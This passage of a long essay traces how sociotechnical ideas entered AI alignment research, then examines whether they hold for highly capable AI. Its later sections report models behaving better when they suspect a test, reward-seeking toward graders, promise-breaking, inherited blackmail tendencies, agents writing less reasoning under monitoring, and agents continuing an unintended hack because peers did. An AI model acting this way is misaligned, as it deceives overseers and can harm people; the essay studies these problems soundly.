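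Some signatories described AI much as the American government had once described nuclear power. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". But the South Korean case shows that some people can hope a technology will bring development while others want to contain it. Andreessen and MIRI both expect AI to become enormously powerful, but Andreessen wants fewer rules and MIRI wants a ban, so that forecast alone isn't enough to decide between the two policies.

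More people argued for slowing AI development as forecasts of the time left until artificial general intelligence got shorter. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause AI development or substantially slow it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

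The letter shows that people can use an expectation to argue for slowing a technology, but so far it doesn't show that the argument works. Three months after the letter appeared, the five companies' commitments had passed $3 trillion. A warning can even attract investors, because someone who reads that AI will soon improve itself may want to own part of it.

Expectations have slowed research before. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes, although nobody had yet been harmed. Researchers largely complied until participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. The field was small, and most of its scientists worked at universities. The universities lost little by waiting a few months, but a company with 30 years of rent to pay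 would lose much more.

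## How these ideas entered alignment research

Some researchers who treat alignment as a process cite the older studies directly. Others picked up a word or an idea through another field, or arrived at it independently. The best-documented route starts with office computing in the 1970s, when designers had to decide how much say a system's future users should have.

### From offices to AI laboratories

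Enid Mumford, whose version of Cherns's nine principles appears above, also developed ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems), a method for designing computer systems. A group of future users listed technical and social options separately, then looked for the pair that worked best together, which is joint optimization in practice. In the 1980s, Mumford applied the Tavistock's ideas to AI when she used ETHICS with sales staff at Digital Equipment Corporation who were going to work with XSEL, an expert system for putting together computer orders.

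Researchers in Scandinavia wanted users to have bargaining power as well as a place in the design group. From 1970, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members understand new computer systems and negotiate over them. Later agreements gave Norwegian workers a right to information about such systems. In the 1980s, typographers in the UTOPIA project helped design newspaper layout tools, partly with cardboard mock-ups. Some of the Scandinavian researchers criticized the Tavistock Institute for assuming that managers and workers wanted the same things. The Scandinavian approach became known as participatory design and spread through research on human-computer interaction.

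In his 1997 essay "Toward a Critical Technical Practice," Philip Agre, who had helped build the game-playing program Pengi, asked AI engineers to keep building while examining the assumptions behind their work. If programs keep failing in the same way, for example, the cause may be the field's idea of what a plan is rather than the code.

### Five traps

The clearest link between science and technology studies and today's AI research is the 2019 paper *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. In it, Selbst, boyd and colleagues criticized computer scientists who treated fairness as a mathematical property of a model. They argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts, and that calling a tool fair apart from its setting is a category error. They described five traps and matched most of them to older concepts.

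| Trap | Mistake | Older idea |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on a model's output | John Law's "heterogeneous engineering", which plans for people and machines together |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit | Akrich's scripts |
| Formalism | Taking one formula for the whole meaning of fairness | Pinch and Bijker's relevant social groups, interpretive flexibility and closure |
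| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Rob Kling's "reinforcement politics", in which groups use new technology to strengthen their position |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must involve technology | Work in human-computer interaction on when not to design |

Their main example is software that helps judges decide whom to detain before trial. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow those recommendations but also detain 10% of the remaining defendants in the first group and 20% in the second, which brings the totals to 37% and 44%. The software's guarantee of equal treatment therefore doesn't extend to who is actually detained.

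People may also change their behavior in response to the software. One risk tool relied partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who work out the purpose of the question have a reason to lie, so using the tool can make it less accurate.

Selbst and colleagues recommend a shift from solutions to process, but they also say that researchers can again analyze fairness as a property of the whole system once they include judges and courts in it. This is still a property view, applied to a larger system. It becomes a process view only if that system keeps changing, as it would if a newly elected government took a tool meant to reduce detention and used it to keep people in jail.

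Pinch and Bijker used closure to explain how arguments over the bicycle ended. Selbst and colleagues turn that explanation into advice, asking researchers to delay closure until the technology addresses the concerns of more groups, including defendants. That goal is reasonable, but the history of the bicycle doesn't show that later closure produces better designs.

Selbst and colleagues credit the term "sociotechnical systems" to science and technology studies, and none of their paper's 73 references is to a Tavistock text. Readers who learned the term from the paper would therefore not have learned about Tavistock's research on miners.

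### Hard choices

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, extended the argument from fairness to safety. They say they are applying a four-decade-old insight from science and technology studies that every technological system is political, which is close to Winner's argument about bridges. They also quote Agre's hope that putting a field's methods at risk would be "a promise of a better way of doing things".

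Most of the theory, however, comes from philosophy. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Chang thinks people resolve such choices by committing to one option. Dobbe and colleagues apply this idea to developers, who often have to choose between values that no measurement can rank.

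One example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of color. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a serious use. Testing could show how many false matches each threshold produces, but not whether Amazon, the police or the public should choose the threshold, or who should answer for a bad choice.

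Chang's theory fits a person choosing a career better than a company choosing for strangers, because the company's choice commits other people as well as itself. Dobbe and colleagues partly address this problem by drawing on Elizabeth Anderson's work on democracy, and they want channels for dissent before, during and after each decision. They compare AI safety to maintaining the cables of a suspension bridge, an early example of viewing safety as a process.

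### Levels, thickness and two directions

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating generative AI at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider systems such as the economy. For medical advice, a tester could count wrong answers, then study whether patients act on them, and later check whether fewer people see a doctor. The framework builds on system safety engineering, which holds that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Although the paper's title includes the word "sociotechnical", this idea about context comes from the study of accidents rather than from the Tavistock Institute.

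Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, proposed "thick alignment" in an Oxford lecture in October 2023. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she drew on the idea of thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a thin description of a wink is that an eyelid closed, and a thick one is that a boy was signaling to a friend. Thin alignment involves encoding values in a model, while thick alignment also involves examining how people use the model, who has power over whom, and what the system means to them.

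Geertz thought anthropologists had to study in villages, not just study them. Nelson's main example of a thicker approach, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, came from a year of consultation. Consultation can reveal what people want, but it is a weaker way to find out what they do. She discussed the idea again with Caroline Green of Oxford in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026).

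*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites Nelson's text and Jacob Foster's "From Thin to Thick". It argues for aligning AI and institutions together, which resembles joint optimization, but the resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from Emery.

Hua Shen and colleagues used the term "bidirectional alignment" in a 2024 review of more than 400 papers. They argued that AI should adapt to people and that people should also adapt to AI, by learning to understand and question it. Domestication researchers had described a similar mutual adaptation between households and televisions. The review draws heavily on human-computer interaction, a field that had already taken up Suchman's work and participatory design, so some of the influence may be indirect.

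### Other ancestors

Process views may have several other roots, some older than the Tavistock Institute. *Positive AI* (2023) notes that economists and lawyers had already studied alignment as the principal-agent problem, and LaCroix's account of misalignment starts from that problem. Großmann's account relies largely on computer science. In an essay on what social science can contribute to the study of AI, Nelson (2026) lists predecessors ranging from Max Weber on rationalization to W. E. B. Du Bois on technology and inequality.

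Process views of alignment also have roots in cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A thermostat, for example, keeps measuring and correcting a room's temperature. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded the field, warned that if people couldn't interfere with a machine because it acted too fast, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. His warning supports both continual correction and getting the purpose right beforehand.

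In System Theoretic Process Analysis, safety engineers list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of a system, and then look for control actions that could lead to a loss. In the Utah acne pilot, one such action might be a physician's approval that arrives after the patient has started the cream. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that participants saw limits to the method. It assumes that people have some control and already know which losses matter, and these assumptions are harder to make about a chatbot that can discuss almost anything.

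Pragmatism, the American philosophy associated with John Dewey, treats values as something people test and revise by living with the consequences. It reached alignment research partly through Anderson, who defends Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment. It also influenced Strauss, so some of the ideas alignment researchers could borrow from his account of articulation work are already pragmatist.

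Technical safety research can also provide an argument for participation without drawing on sociology. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, a system that optimizes only some of the things a person cares about will eventually sacrifice the rest. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the result so that each thing matters to a different person. Suppose a system that used to give two people 5 units of effort each is now rewarded only for what the first receives. It will give the first all 10 units and the second nothing. Leaving someone out therefore makes them worse off than before, as well as denying them the benefits. The result depends on the two people's interests being independent. If the second person also gains when the first does, exclusion may do little harm.

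### A survey of 281 papers

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examined how researchers justify their idea of good AI behavior. Dönmez and Falenska started with 37,260 papers on computational linguistics published from 2022 to August 2025. They kept the 1,089 that had an English abstract and at least two keywords, such as "moral" or "preferences". After they removed unrelated topics, three annotators read 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment. Of these, 291 had a social focus, and 281 of those dealt only with text.

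The annotators labelled what a paper was trying to align as "underspecified" in 69 of the 281 papers, about a quarter. This was the most common label, followed by safety with 62. Dönmez and Falenska write that researchers rarely justify their design choices with theory, but they don't count how many name a framework. They cite 24 works that explicitly ground their idea of values, morals or culture in a well-known theory: seven on values, 11 on morals and six on culture. If all 24 are among the 281, they make up about 9%. The true share could be higher, because Dönmez and Falenska closely read only the papers on values, morals and culture, 66 by their topic counts, and sampled the rest.

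The frameworks these papers discuss include Schwartz's theory of basic values and Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which measure what people value. None comes from the Tavistock or from the studies of scallops and bicycles. This is weaker evidence about borrowing than it may seem, because the surveyors chose the label "sociotechnical" and most of the papers never claimed it. A search of the original collection for "sociotech" found it in no titles and only four abstracts, though it may have missed the spelling "socio-technical". The annotators also differed at first on what counted as social. After they discussed their differences, their average agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

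### What dropped out

Researchers who use the word "sociotechnical" often mean only that they take social effects into account. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes a sociotechnical approach as placing the risks of AI within the broader systems AI belongs to. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, uses "sociotechnical alignment" to mean fitting AI systems to collective welfare, largely through regulation. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, uses the word for a view that combines technical safety with institutional reform, and cites neither sociotechnical systems theory nor science and technology studies.

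The *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) cites Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper on coal mining but leaves out the self-managing groups that made that paper famous. It describes the technical part of a sociotechnical system as things like data and training algorithms.

The Tavistock researchers wanted workers to run their own work, within limits that managers set. In AI, participation more often means supplying opinions. At the Stanford workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a model and could propose new ones. A model trained on the resulting constitution performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed slightly less bias, but the participants didn't control what happened next. An audience member asked how participants could challenge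 their constitution as citizens do, through lawsuits or disobedience. Others questioned whether AI companies should run democratic projects at all.

The raters who do much of the work of training are probably the people whose position most resembles the miners'. In the survey's largest group, 75 papers on optimizing models for people's preferences, raters appear mainly as a source of data. A Tavistock researcher would have asked who sets the raters' pace and pay, and whether they could organize the rating better themselves.

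Alignment research also often left out the study of actual practice. Suchman filmed people using a copier, and Orr followed technicians on visits to customers. Much of the surveyed research on values instead compares a model's questionnaire answers with people's, which can't show what either does in a real case.

### In defense of loose borrowing

Developers can benefit from asking sociotechnical questions without knowing Trist's work. The Tavistock researchers themselves borrowed the idea of an open system from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, and they applied it to coal mines without expecting a mine to behave like a cell. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) presents sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis. Engineers still need to know whether the code works, and the social questions matter most once people start using the system.

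People who borrow a concept without reading the literature behind it also miss the objections to it. Someone who learns that all technology is political may never hear that Joerges undermined the most famous example. And if "sociotechnical" means only "including social effects", no result could count against a sociotechnical view. Joint optimization was easier to disprove, because it implied that improving the technology alone would give disappointing results. Researchers can test claims like this without using the word "sociotechnical", as in the comparison of single AI agents with AI consultancies.

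## Whether the traditions' assumptions about machines hold for highly capable AI

Researchers who borrow from the older traditions also inherit those traditions' assumptions about machines. Earlier researchers studied conveyors, bicycles, door springs and photocopiers. Most of them assumed that a machine runs the same way whether or not someone is examining it, and that any character it has comes more from how people use it than from how engineers make it. They also assumed that the social part of a sociotechnical system consists of people, and that people who dislike the result have time to change it.

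Few writers in these traditions wrote these assumptions down, and Callon would have rejected the one about people, because he counted scallops among his participants. The assumptions were all reasonable for the machines in question, but they are much less safe for highly capable AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people on long tasks and can plan, adapt and model the people overseeing them.

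### Machines that suspect a test

People often behave differently when they know someone is studying them, as the Xerox technician did by keeping a clean manual for inspectors. Machines rarely behaved differently under study, and those that did had been rigged. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had written that behavior on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible.

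The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

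A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, and it is reasonable to consider it, since the tests often do look artificial. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some direct evidence on behavior. In it, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model of the same generation, a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

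Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 supports the same conclusion. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators used tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. The judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

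A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may treat the suspicion as permission to behave worse. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

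If the suspicion mostly improves behavior, tests can mislead badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks someone is testing it and in 30% of other cases, and that it suspects a test 96% of the time in the laboratory but only 10% of the time at work. These rates are invented, apart from the 96%, and they treat considering a test as believing in one. Testers would then measure

0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%,

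while customers would get

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.5%.

A sociologist could reasonably reply that if models behave differently under examination, researchers should study them at work, and that this supports the process view. Ethnographers never trusted what people did in a formal test, which is why Orr rode along with technicians and Suchman sat in offices. But supervisors at work also need the model to behave naturally while they watch, and 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was present.

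Models also need less written reasoning than they used to. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

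Developers can also try to train a model to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, as Claude's constitution calls for. Before release, a developer can measure whether the training has worked by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did. A model that passed many such comparisons would deserve more trust, though the comparison relies on the model believing that the version without the hint is real.

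### Dispositions that form in training

It made sense to study television by focusing on what happened in the living room, because a television has no tendencies of its own. A language model already has many when people start using it, and recent work has begun to show how it acquires them.

Much of current models' training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do the task, but it may instead learn to find out what the grader rewards. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

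Models can act on such beliefs without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the effect of the belief instead. They used a harmless choice between two ways of writing the same code, a "list comprehension" and a "for-loop". The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a model and make two copies.
2. Train one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
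3. Train the other copy on the reverse.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of writing comprehensions minus the second's. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the other authority's preference would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that had read only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too and write them for that reason.

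Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

They then did the same with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finished work. This belief made little difference to the early version. A developer who saw the late version only when it believed graders rewarded honesty could easily have mistaken its good behavior for honesty.

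The researchers tried the method on models with known dispositions to check that the gap measured what they thought it did. Redwood Research had trained one open model to cheat its graders, and its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The finding may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Although this was a course project, its failure to replicate the finding suggests that the outcome depends on the details of the training, and so that the cause still lies in how the model is made.

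### Why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that training exerts on a trait, so that people can compare them instead of arguing from intuition.

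The central idea resembles natural selection. In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be how strongly training reinforces that answer. In the simplest case, where training changes only how often the model gives each answer, the average of s changes in one round by

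Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average reinforcement. The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive when answers with the trait get more reinforcement than the rest.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants. These earn a reward 80% of the time, and the others 60% of the time, so the average is 0.62. If reinforcement is proportional to reward, then

Δs̄ = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.62 ≈ 0.029,

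and the share rises from 10% to about 13%. After ten rounds it is 66%. Nobody had to want a model that studies its grader, and the grader's only fault was being a little easier to please than to satisfy properly.

The equation requires only a correlation, so a trait that does nothing to earn the reward will still spread if it tends to accompany answers that do. This is the "hitchhiking" in the paper's title. The paper's simulation rewarded only the quality of an action, and traits that happened to accompany quality became more common.

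*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a toy calculation, suppose there are 100 rounds of training, and each multiplies the weight of any successful strategy by 1.1. If all 100 rounds use one kind of task, a narrow trick and a general habit of pleasing the grader grow equally. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each narrow trick grows for only ten rounds, while the general habit grows for all 100. The habit then gains on each trick by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, so it could start out 1,000 times rarer and still become more common. In the essay's own, more careful model, reward-seeking can also overcome a rarer start if the training is varied enough.

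This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the obvious way to produce good behavior that holds across settings. That variety could strengthen either honesty or a habit of looking honest to graders, depending on how often the graders can tell the two apart.

A model's traits can also come from other models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two traits of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that had written some of its training examples. For small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but leaving the prompts out did not. The engineers could not find the traits by reading the data, and customers played no part in producing them.

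The best reply is that how people use a model affects how later models are made. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the deployed copies of an agent as a population under selection, in which some ways of balancing two objectives help the population grow and others hold it back. For instance, if customers drop agents that refuse too often, later versions will refuse less. Users' preferences do reach the next model this way, but slowly and through the developer, and in the meantime every copy has the dispositions it had at release.

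Another reply is that training is decisive but does not produce one settled character. *RL creates split personas* argues, without new experiments, that a heavily trained model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in its current context. The same model could then be scrupulous in a chat but cheat on a coding task. If so, the people who set up the context still have a lot of influence over how the model behaves, but they are choosing among personas that training created.

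A constructivist could add that a laboratory is also a social place, where people write the graders and argue about them. This is true, and would be a good subject for an ethnography. The traditions' methods would still apply, but at an earlier stage, in the laboratory rather than in the homes and workplaces where those researchers expected to find the answer.

### Cheating among agents

The social system that Trist described in a mine was made up of miners. Companies now run groups of AI agents that divide up work and check one another's results, which means that much of what looks like the social part of the system may contain no people.

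Such agents may pick up bad conduct from one another. Großmann quotes from METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents noted that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended, but continued. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

One remark is weak evidence of what caused the agent's behavior, because a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its actions, and this agent also mentioned that the task was impossible. But the agent did cite what its peers were doing as a reason to continue.

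An AI agent that carries on with something because its peers are already doing it looks like a very fast version of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster describes how engineers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the seals of the shuttle's boosters, because each flight that returned safely with damaged seals made further damage seem more normal.

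If cheating spreads this way, the structure of the network should matter too. Suppose a cheating agent passes the habit to 40% of the agents it works with. An agent with three new teammates would convert 1.2 of them on average, so cheating would spread. With two, it would convert 0.8, and cheating would die out. The 40% is invented, and a real figure would vary with the model and the task, but the calculation gives a manager a reason to try limiting cheating by keeping teams small and separate, without changing the model.

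It is less clear whether punishing one agent for cheating would stop others from copying the cheat. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than the others. When Bandura then offered treats for copying it, the difference disappeared, because all the children had learned how to do it and some had only been holding back. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat rejected has also learned how to do it, and a manager can't assume it will hold back.

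The agents in the hacking incident may not have been conforming to a group. They may have learned from a teammate's cheating that a shortcut existed, or continued in the manner of the text in front of them, as language models tend to do. If agents cheated just as often after finding the same trick in a manual, the group would only be passing on information. If they cheated more when the trick came from a teammate, and more still when it came from several, words like "norm" and "peer" would be justified.

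Some scholars would object to those words in any case. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a huge scale and have often been mistaken for beings with intentions. On this view, cheating agents resemble a bureaucracy in which a bad form gets copied from office to office. The comparison is useful because social scientists have studied markets and bureaucracies for a century without deciding whether these institutions have minds.

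The traditions' assumptions about machines are harder to reconcile with what Højmark and colleagues found. Their model changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, even when this went against the user's wishes, which a badly designed form does not do. Researchers can measure this sensitivity, as Højmark and colleagues did, without deciding whether the model has intentions.

Groups of AI agents add to what sociologists can study, because sociologists study groups as groups and testing agents one at a time can't reveal what they do when their peers cheat. But sociologists' usual explanations fit agents poorly. They tend to explain conduct by interests, careers, loyalties and fear of disgrace, and an agent that exists for an afternoon has few of these. When Shen and colleagues switched their AI consultancies to a newer model, most of the difference in ethics between teams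 and single agents disappeared. If a new model resisted a cheating teammate as well as it resisted temptation when working alone, the apparent effect of the group would depend largely on the model.

### Whether there is time to revise

The coal-face teams could reorganize themselves the next day, and cyclists could buy a different bicycle. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, doubted that societies can usually change technology so easily. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

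Collingridge did not conclude that people should forecast better. He advised them to prefer decisions that they could easily correct, and called such decisions corrigible, a word that AI researchers now use for systems that accept correction. His idea comes down to three lengths of time. If it takes D to discover a mistake, C to correct it, and L before correction becomes impractical, revision works only when

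D + C < L.

AI changes how long it takes to discover a fault, how long it takes to correct it, and how long it takes for the fault to become entrenched. Correction can be very quick, because a developer can withdraw or retrain a model it runs itself. Discovery may be getting slower, if models behave well under examination. People disagree about how quickly faults become entrenched. If discovery and correction together take seven months, a developer has time to spare when a faulty model takes a year to become indispensable. But if the model is helping to design its successor after four months, the fault may already have been passed on by the time it is corrected.

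In studies of electricity networks and the German chemical industry, the historian Thomas Hughes argued that a technological system acquires momentum as it grows. As people invest money, skills and careers in a system, it becomes harder for them to shape and increasingly shapes what they do. One of his cases was hydrogenation, the high-pressure chemistry that the company BASF used to make ammonia. After the First World War, BASF's engineers looked for other uses for their knowledge and made methanol, then gasoline from coal, which cost far more than ordinary gasoline. By 1933, BASF was part of IG Farben, which had invested so much in the process that it made an agreement with the new Nazi government to guarantee a price for the gasoline.

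Hughes thought that breaking momentum usually takes a large shock. The AI industry's $3 trillion in commitments seems to give it this kind of momentum, which makes the whole enterprise hard to stop but doesn't make any particular model hard to change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society has time to adapt to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. This explanation fits the Tavistock researchers' view that technology and the organization of work must be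 designed together.

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is the decisive stage and that the best defenses belong there: limits on what a system can access, audits, and institutions that can absorb a shock. They see deception by models as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before release and throughout use. They also expect businesses to withhold important powers from systems that haven't proved reliable.

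In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they clarified that "normal" did not mean mild or predictable. Two months later, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of points on which they agreed. Among other things, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something much stronger arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether and when that would happen, and forecasts of its arrival have since moved much earlier.

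*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, argued that people were already adopting AI faster than the essay allowed, and that a company using AI to speed up its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to change. The second point seems to be the strongest one against Narayanan and Kapoor. An AI laboratory also has to adopt AI, but it may face the fewest obstacles of any organization, since its staff know the tools and no regulator has to approve each use. The slow adoption stage that gives everyone else time to revise could be very short there.

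Each side can point to something it would expect to see and the other would not.

| Question | What would favor adoption as the decisive stage | What would favor the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI keep speeding up AI research? | The gains level off because experiments need computers and time | Each generation shortens the work on the next |
| Where do serious failures begin? | In products, after a customer connects a model to something unsuitable | In training or testing, before customers have the model |
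| What happens when one model goes to many workplaces? | Its failures differ and stop when the workplace changes | The same failure appears everywhere until the developer retrains it |
| Do ordinary controls hold? | Access limits and audits contain each new model about as well as the last | Stronger models get past controls that held weaker ones |

The evidence so far is mixed. Programmers who adopted AI produced far more code but only modestly more software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up one company's progress supports their critics, if it holds. The attack at AISI began in a test, so it can't be blamed on a careless customer, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in other companies' models. But people noticed the attack, investigated it and published what they learned, so in that case there was time to revise.

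Evidence about adoption will be the easier of the two kinds to get, because adoption happens in hospitals and offices, where anyone can watch it, and shows up in statistics. Evidence that would favor the laboratory comes from inside a few companies, on models that outsiders can't use, and some of the evidence behind METR's estimate is still private. If the critics are right, the clearest proof would come at about the time when it was too late to act on it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and his advice would be to fund the inspections now, while a mistake about who is right is still easy to correct.
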